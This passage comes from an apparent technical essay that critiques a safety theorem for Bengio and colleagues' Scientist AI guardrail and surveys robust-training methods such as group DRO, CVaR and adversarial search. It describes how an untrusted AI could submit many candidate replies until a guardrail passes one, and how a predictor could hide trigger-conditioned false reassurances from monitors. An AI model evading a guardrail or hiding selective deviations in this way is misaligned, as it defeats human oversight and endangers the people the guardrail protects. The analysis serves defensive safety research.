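Another problem is that the scaling that turned a loss band into a sphere hides large errors on rare queries. With 1,000 queries and an average excess loss of 0.001 nats, each query contributes about a thousandth of that loss, or 0.000001 nats, at a random point on the sphere. If a query makes up a thousandth of the training distribution, its excess loss when it comes up is 0.001 nats, which is small. If it makes up a millionth, its excess loss is 1 nat.

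An excess loss of 0.88 nats was enough for a predictor to report a 20 percent risk as 0.1 percent. So if the 10 harmful queries are this rare in training, a predictor can be badly wrong on all of them while they account for their ordinary 1 percent share of the loss. That share has a probability of 44 percent. The quadratic approximation is rough for errors this large, but the loss clearly does little to restrict them. If the signs of the errors were independent, about one such predictor in a thousand would understate the risk on all 10 queries.

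Bengio and colleagues write in Remark B.4 that dangerous low-loss predictors can stop being rare if harmful deviations lie along flat directions of the loss, meaning directions in which a predictor can change a lot with little change in loss. Their remedy is to require a minimum training weight for safety queries.

The data also cannot rule out a deviation in situations that never occurred in training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) coins the word "saferous" for responses that are safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E held throughout training, a model could equally well have learned "safe" or "saferous" from the same data.

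The Scientist AI design partly addresses this problem. Its training target is the posterior, which gives a definite answer even to queries about situations where E fails, so training can in principle include such queries and penalize wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues say that this turns generalization from training to deployment into an optimization problem. But the data cannot distinguish "safe" from "saferous" on these queries, so the distinction depends on the prior, which favors the shorter description.

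### What untrained networks can tell us

R_shell refers to untrained networks, and hardly any have a low loss. Suppose a random network has a one in ten chance of answering any given query well enough for a low-loss band. If the answers were independent, the chance of answering 1,000 queries that well would be 10^(−1,000). Nobody will ever draw such a network by chance, so nobody can count how many are dangerous.

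The theorem still depends on their proportions, and there is little reason to think the few random networks that happen to predict well resemble the ones that training finds. C_bad has to account for the whole difference. The theorem also requires that training never reach a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. A network whose initial parameters all come from a limited range might violate this, because training can push them outside that range.

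The high-loss bands pose a different problem. According to Appendix B, it helps that untrained networks start with log-odds near zero (probabilities near 50 percent), because a false reassurance requires a low probability of harm. That reasoning holds for a guardrail that blocks anything with a predicted risk above, say, 1 percent. But the Scientist AI guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of staying silent. An untrained network puts both near 50 percent, so the predicted increase in risk is about zero and the guardrail releases everything.

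If the system output only the Predictor's own answers, this would probably be harmless, since they would all be near 50 percent and carry no information. But in the chatbot example, the guardrail would let every reply through. Nearly all untrained networks would then be dangerous by the paper's definition, R_shell would be close to 1, and the product C_bad × R_shell would not limit anything.

The band-by-band version fixes this problem, because it weights each band by how often training ends there, and no developer would deploy an untrained network. The example also raises a problem about coordination that is harder to fix. A network that has failed to learn what makes a reply harmful produces all ten thousand false reassurances, even though they look like an elaborate conspiracy when described one by one. A trained network could have the same blind spot in one area. Bengio and colleagues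 exclude "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" from their argument, but that exclusion doesn't cover mistakes that come from a shared blind spot, because these are honest but coordinated.

### Harms that need few errors

If each of 10,000 errors has an independent 1 percent chance of occurring, the probability that all of them occur is 10^(−20,000). The probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99^10,000, which differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Under these assumptions, a harm that requires every error is practically impossible, but a harm that requires only one wrong release, such as the recipe for a toxin, is practically certain.

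The paper leaves out such cases, and LawZero said when announcing it that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. For those mistakes, designers have to rely on the Predictor's accuracy and on conservative margins.

The line between the two kinds of harm also depends on who proposes the actions. The calculation for the chatbot assumes that the guardrail sees one fixed reply per turn. Suppose instead that the chatbot is pursuing the harm and can submit up to 1,000 alternative replies per turn until one passes. If the guardrail has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly passing each reply, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.996 percent per turn, and the chance of success on all 10,000 turns is 65 percent. The guardrail's errors don't need to be coordinated in this case, because the chatbot does the coordinating.

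Bengio and colleagues leave defenses against adversarial queries to future work, which is reasonable for a first theorem. Still, an untrusted AI system under the Predictor's supervision might well search for replies that pass. Limiting the number of attempts would help a great deal. With 100 attempts per turn instead of 1,000, the chance of success on all turns falls to about 10^(−1,980).

*AI Safety* (2026), which appeared two months after the theorem, calls consequence-invariant training a distinctive part of the design. It also proposes supplementing the Predictor's risk assessments with other safeguards that are varied and partly independent. If another monitor had different blind spots, a feature shared by all of the Predictor's answers would not be enough on its own to let the harm through.

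### A test that can only refute

Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers would create many random networks and record their losses, then do the same for many independent training runs. They would then search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

This follows only if the search samples the band fairly. If researchers deliberately made a thousand dangerous predictors, that would not show how common such predictors are in the band. A count among ordinary training runs is more informative. If 3 runs in 100 produced a dangerous predictor, nobody could claim that C_bad × R_shell is one in a billion, although the count would not show which of the two factors was too large.

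Finding no dangerous predictor proves much less than finding one. After 1,000 independent training runs without a dangerous predictor, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion would take about 3 billion such runs. A few runs with similar results don't show that every run would turn out the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, reports that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, but that some runs differ substantially.

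Testers also need to recognize a dangerous predictor. The definition requires evaluating the whole deployment under the posterior, which nobody can compute, so testers would have to use a proxy, such as false reassurances on questions with known answers.

The paper acknowledges that experiments of this kind cannot certify a small R_shell by themselves. It suggests using methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states of a system have a given energy, with loss in place of energy. One such method adds noise to gradient descent so that it keeps moving through a loss band instead of settling at one point. This could reach low-loss networks that random sampling never would, but if it starts from a trained network, it may stay near that network and miss most of the band.

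They propose a more direct check for C_bad. Within a band, researchers would use some proxy measure to label networks as dangerous, then test whether gradients, curvature or other quantities that influence training predict the label. A strong predictor would be a warning that training could concentrate on dangerous networks even without rewarding harm. The check requires both dangerous and non-dangerous networks at the same loss, and if dangerous ones are as rare as the theorem requires, researchers will have to build them deliberately.

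## Can the training objective stop error from concentrating?

A predictor can be badly wrong on a rare class of queries because the class has little weight in the average loss that training minimizes. Its average excess loss on that class can be as high as ε/π(S), where π(S) is the class's share of training queries. But developers choose what training minimizes, so they can change the weights in the average or replace the average with a quantity that depends more on the worst queries.

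### Giving safety queries more weight

The simplest change is to oversample the rare queries that matter. Suppose questions about the risk of releasing an answer make up one in a million queries, and developers raise their share of the training data to 5 percent. If the predictor's excess loss on the new mix is 0.001 nats, its average excess loss on these questions is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, its answers to them are off by at most 10 percentage points on average. With the same overall excess loss but no oversampling, the bound would be 1,000 nats. Oversampling hardly affects the other queries, whose bound rises from 0.001 to 0.00105 nats.

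Developers have to measure ε in the new proportions. If a predictor reports every 20 percent risk in the family as 0.1 percent, the error adds only 0.00000088 nats to the average in the old proportions, but 0.044 nats in the new ones. A predictor with an average excess of 0.001 nats in the new proportions therefore can't be making this error throughout the family.

Bengio and colleagues include oversampling in the Scientist AI design and call it safety-query coverage. They require J to be a weighted average of per-query losses in which safety queries have a total weight of at least τ. The safety queries are the guardrail's own questions about the harm H, and they must include every query whose released answer could change the probability of H. The paper leaves the value of τ to the designers.

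Error can still concentrate inside the family. With τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, a predictor can assign a probability of 0.1 percent to a 20 percent risk on 2.3 percent of the safety queries. If the family has a million equally weighted queries, that is about 23,000 false reassurances, more than twice the number required for the harm in the chatbot example. To hold every query in the family to 0.02 nats in this way, developers would need an average excess of a billionth of a nat.

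They could divide the family into smaller classes and oversample each one, but the weights have to add up to 1. At most 20 separate classes can have 5 percent each, and using all 20 would leave nothing for other queries.

Oversampling also adds no new information. Raising a class from one in a million records to 5 percent makes each of its records appear 50,000 times as often. A large network could memorize the recorded answers, which would lower the training loss without improving its answers to new questions. Developers of a Scientist AI could write new safety queries instead of repeating old ones, because the posterior defines an answer to any query, but they would have to train on a computable substitute for that answer.

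### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Oversampling fixes the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, adjusts them during training so that the group with the highest loss gets the most attention. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a network with parameters θ, the objective is

minimize over θ the largest L_g(θ) = minimize over θ the maximum over weights q of Σ q_g·L_g(θ).

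The two forms are equal because a weighted average of the groups' losses is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The second form describes a game in which one player chooses the weights to raise the loss and the other chooses the network's parameters to lower it.

The standard algorithm comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). All groups start with equal weight. At each step the algorithm draws examples from one group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(η·loss) for a small number η, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step multiplied by the group's weight. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2 nats and η is 0.1. If the losses don't change, ten updates for each group raise the second group's weight from 50 to 73 percent. Once the network improves on that group,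 the weights shift back.

If the worst group's average loss on new data is L, then the average loss is at most L for any mix of questions from the named groups, even if every question comes from a group that was tiny in training. But this bound applies only to averages within groups, so the average loss on a subset of a group can exceed L.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network must recognize hair color, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" usually but not always indicate a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on new examples, on average and in the worst group.

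| Task and training | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3%, worst 60.0% | 97.4%, worst 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7%, worst 21.3% | 96.6%, worst 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8%, worst 41.1% | 94.7%, worst 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8%, worst 37.8% | 93.5%, worst 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5%, worst 65.7% | 82.0%, worst 66.4% |
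| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8%, worst 66.0% | 81.4%, worst 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO did not help on CelebA and barely helped on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to classify at least 99 percent of the training examples in every group correctly, which left almost no training error for the worst-group objective to reduce. They failed on new examples from the rare groups because they had fitted the few training examples from those groups without learning the right pattern.

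Regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, changed this. Sagawa and colleagues either penalized large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual or stopped training early. The network then could not fit every example, and the objective determined where the remaining errors fell. Average-loss training put them on the rare groups, while group DRO did not. The best results therefore came from networks that fit the training data less closely. When training on Waterbirds stopped early, group DRO classified only 80 percent of the training images correctly, but 86 percent of the worst group of new images. A low training loss, even in every group, is poor evidence about new queries if the network could have achieved it by memorizing the training data.

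They also compared group DRO with oversampling that drew every group equally often. Oversampling came close to group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the two image tasks, with 88.0 percent against 91.4 and 83.3 against 88.9. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8 percent, slightly below average-loss training and 13 points below group DRO. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so equal weights don't produce equal losses. With neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that do as well as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but any fixed weights give a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

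Small groups remain a problem because a network overfits them more. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by trial, gave small groups more priority. With this change, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, and average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

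### Subtracting the irreducible loss

Worst-group training can leave a probabilistic predictor with avoidable error in one group when another group has a higher irreducible loss, and accuracy figures don't reveal this flaw. Suppose one group of questions is about fair coin tosses and another is about arithmetic. The irreducible loss is 0.693 nats for the coins and zero for the arithmetic. A predictor that is perfect on coins has a worst-group loss of 0.693 even if it gives the correct answer to every sum a probability of only 50 percent.

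Training on raw worst-group log loss is likely to neglect safety queries. If an action has a 1 percent risk of harm, the irreducible loss is only 0.056 nats. A predictor could put that risk at 10^(−20) and have a loss of 0.46 nats, still well below the 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss. Training would therefore leave this error uncorrected and continue on coin tosses, where the loss can't be reduced further.

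The remedy is to compare groups by excess loss, the loss above the irreducible minimum. The largest excess over all groups is zero only if every group's excess is zero, so minimizing it keeps the unique optimum that the Scientist AI argument needs, provided every query has some weight in some group. But this requires estimating each group's irreducible loss. If the estimate for one group is 0.1 nats too high relative to the others, an extra 0.1 nats of real error in that group goes uncounted.

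DoReMi, a 2023 method for choosing the mix of texts used to train a language model, uses a second model's loss as the baseline. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), it minimizes the largest excess over that reference model's loss across domains, and noise in the domains' losses can make the domains' weights swing substantially during training. Comparing against a reference model also cancels out any errors the two models share. Models with similar designs and data share most of their errors, so this baseline could hide much of the new model's error.

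### The worst fraction of queries

Group DRO needs a list of groups. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance, does not. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose nine of ten equally common queries have an excess loss of 0.01 nats and the tenth has 1 nat. The average is 0.109, and CVaR at α = 0.2 is the mean of the two highest values, 0.505. It can also be written as

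CVaR_α = the minimum over c of c + (1/α)·E[max(loss − c, 0)],

where the best c is the loss at which the worst fraction begins. In the example c is 0.01, and the formula gives 0.01 + 5 × 0.099 = 0.505. In this form, only cases with a loss above c affect training.

Any set of queries that makes up at least a fraction α of the training distribution has an average loss no higher than CVaR_α, even if nobody identified the set in advance. But a class with a share far below α can still have a large error.

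Log loss rewards honest probabilities, but minimizing its CVaR over single recorded outcomes can reward dishonest ones, because the worst cases then include outcomes that were merely unlucky. For the coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, if the forecast for heads is above 50 percent, the worst 30 percent of tosses are all the tails. A forecaster who minimizes CVaR at α = 0.3 should therefore say 50 percent instead of 70. Even at α = 0.9, the best forecast is 67 percent. A developer who wants a Scientist AI to approach the posterior would have to apply CVaR to the average excess loss of queries or groups.

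Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, did this for text. They trained small language models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, mixed with varying amounts of news, and tested the models on new Yelp sentences. With Yelp alone, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 32. When news made up 90 percent of the mixture, perplexity rose to 43, or about 0.3 nats more per word, even though the model had seen the same number of review sentences.

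Their method, topic CVaR, sorts sentences into ten topics by automatic clustering and minimizes the mean excess loss over the worst topics. They estimated each topic's irreducible loss with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. The estimates only have to get the differences between topics right, because adding the same amount to every estimate does not change which topics are worst. Topic CVaR lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on the mixture with 90 percent news, which undid about half of the damage. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

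Both parts of the method were necessary. When the worst cases could be any set of sentences, perplexity rose above 80, because the hardest sentences were often ungrammatical ones that no user would write. When Oren and colleagues compared topics by raw loss, training focused almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews.

The fractions in this experiment are far larger than the classes that matter for safety. Training became unstable for small α, so the researchers used 0.2 even when the reviews made up only a tenth of the data. At α = 0.000001, a batch of 1,000 queries would usually contain none from the worst fraction.

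### Every distribution within a given distance

A third approach protects against any change in what users ask, up to a limit on its size. The objective is the highest average loss over all query distributions π′ with KL(π′‖π) ≤ r, where π is the training distribution. Exponential tilting gives the worst such distribution by multiplying each query's frequency under π by e^(s·loss) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A larger r gives a larger s.

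Suppose a predictor has an excess loss of 1 nat on one query in a thousand and none elsewhere. Raising the share of those queries to 10 percent is a change of

0.1·ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.37 nats.

A limit of r = 0.37 therefore covers users who ask these questions 100 times as often as in training, whose average excess is 0.1 nats instead of 0.001. Covering users who ask only these questions would require r = ln(1,000) = 6.9, or 13.8 if the questions made up one in a million in training.

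The table applies each objective to this predictor, and to one that makes the same error on one query in a million.

| Objective | Value, class of 1 in 1,000 (nats) | Value, class of 1 in a million (nats) | Users it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.001 | 0.000001 | Those who ask as in training |
| Average, class raised to 5 percent | 0.05 | 0.05 | The named class, up to a factor of 20 |
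| CVaR at α = 1 percent | 0.1 | 0.0001 | Any group with a share of at least 1 percent |
| KL limit of 0.37 nats | 0.1 | 0.04 | Any mix of queries within 0.37 nats |
| Worst group, class named | 1 | 1 | Any mix of the named groups |

The last objective gives the error its full weight, but only if the developers knew which class to name. Among the objectives that don't require named classes, the KL limit gives much more weight to a very rare error than CVaR does, because a change of 0.37 nats can raise a one-in-a-million class to nearly 4 percent of the total weight.

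That sensitivity is also a weakness. Sagawa and colleagues warn that robustness to every nearby distribution can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to users who will never exist. Garbled records also have high losses, so they can dominate the worst case. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a 2021 remedy that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples. This makes sense for corrupted data, but a selective deviation would also appear as a handful of queries with extreme losses, so the rule would discard those queries too.

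### Results with recent language models

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas after a language model's initial training, by repeatedly training on whichever data source currently seems worst. The method keeps a running estimate of each source's loss and adds a bonus for sources it has not sampled recently, since their estimates may be out of date. In supervised fine-tuning, the worst source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps.

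The experiments covered six combinations of model and task, with models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and two to four sources each. Compared with sampling all sources equally, accuracy on the worst source or test rose in all six, by 1.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Average accuracy rose in three and fell in the other three, by at most 1.5 points. In one setting with three runs per method, the average gain on the worst source was 2.6 points, with a reported spread of 1.0. The theoretical guarantee assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

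The groups can also be based on the model's own performance. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted about 14,000 reasoning problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and moved a problem to another group when its success rate clearly changed. Their algorithm gave more weight to groups with a high mean loss, so a rare group could receive as much weight as a common one. For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 9.7, 13.1 and 9.0 percent higher than with standard reinforcement learning.

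Grouping by difficulty works here because a program can check the answers. A program usually cannot check an estimated probability of harm, so a falsely reassuring estimate would not move its query into the difficult group. These experiments also measured accuracy or reward, not excess log loss.

Worst-group results are easy to overrate. Suppose ten groups all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and a test has 400 examples from each. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the lowest of the ten will be around 77 percent by chance. If developers try many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, part of its apparent gain will be luck.

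Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this for prompts, the instructions developers give a language model. In a task of detecting toxic comments that mention different social groups, the best of 36 prompts improved worst-group accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. If none of the prompts had been better than the original, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average. In another task, they divided the same test examples into ten random groups, and the number of statistically significant gains fell from 17 to zero, although the model's answers hadn't changed.

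The worst-group figure can also understate progress. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest accuracy, so the worst-group figure rose by only 2.4 points. Four prompts significantly helped the initially worst group on one model, but none of them helped it on either of two other models.

The gains that Sagawa and colleagues found on image tasks are too large to be due to this kind of luck. But a guardrail's developers would be looking for small differences in rare events, where chance matters far more.

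### Searching for bad queries

All these objectives depend on the bad queries appearing in training. In an adversarial search, testers or a program look for these queries directly. They start from a query, change its wording or context, keep the changes that make the answer worse, and repeat. They can then add the queries they find to the training data with a high weight.

Such a search can find errors that random testing would almost certainly miss. If one safety query in a million gets a badly wrong answer, a random test of 10,000 queries has a 1 percent chance of including such a query. A search that follows hints, such as a risk estimate that drops slightly whenever the text mentions a certain supplier, may find one in only a few hundred attempts. It can also find queries that never occur in the training distribution, so no weighted average of training losses covers them.

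A search that finds an error proves that the largest error is at least that large, but a failed search sets no upper limit. If a million queries drawn at random from a distribution produce no bad answers, developers can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3 in a million queries from that distribution get one. They can't say this after a million failed adversarial attempts, because those attempts aren't a random sample.

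A search may also have no hints to follow. Suppose a predictor gives false answers only when the context contains one particular string of 20 letters, and a partial match has no effect on the answer. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings, so a billion attempts per second for a year would cover about one in 600 billion. A bound would require some guarantee about untried queries, for example that similar queries always get similar answers. A selective deviation like this one would violate that assumption.

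Testers must also recognize a bad answer when they see one, which is hard if it agrees with the answers to related questions.

Finding no errors becomes less informative when developers repeatedly train on the queries that a search finds. Each round removes errors that the search method is good at finding, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones it misses. After many rounds, the search may fail because the predictor has become accurate or because training has fitted the predictor to the search method. Developers could partly distinguish these explanations by keeping one search method out of training and using it only for the final test.
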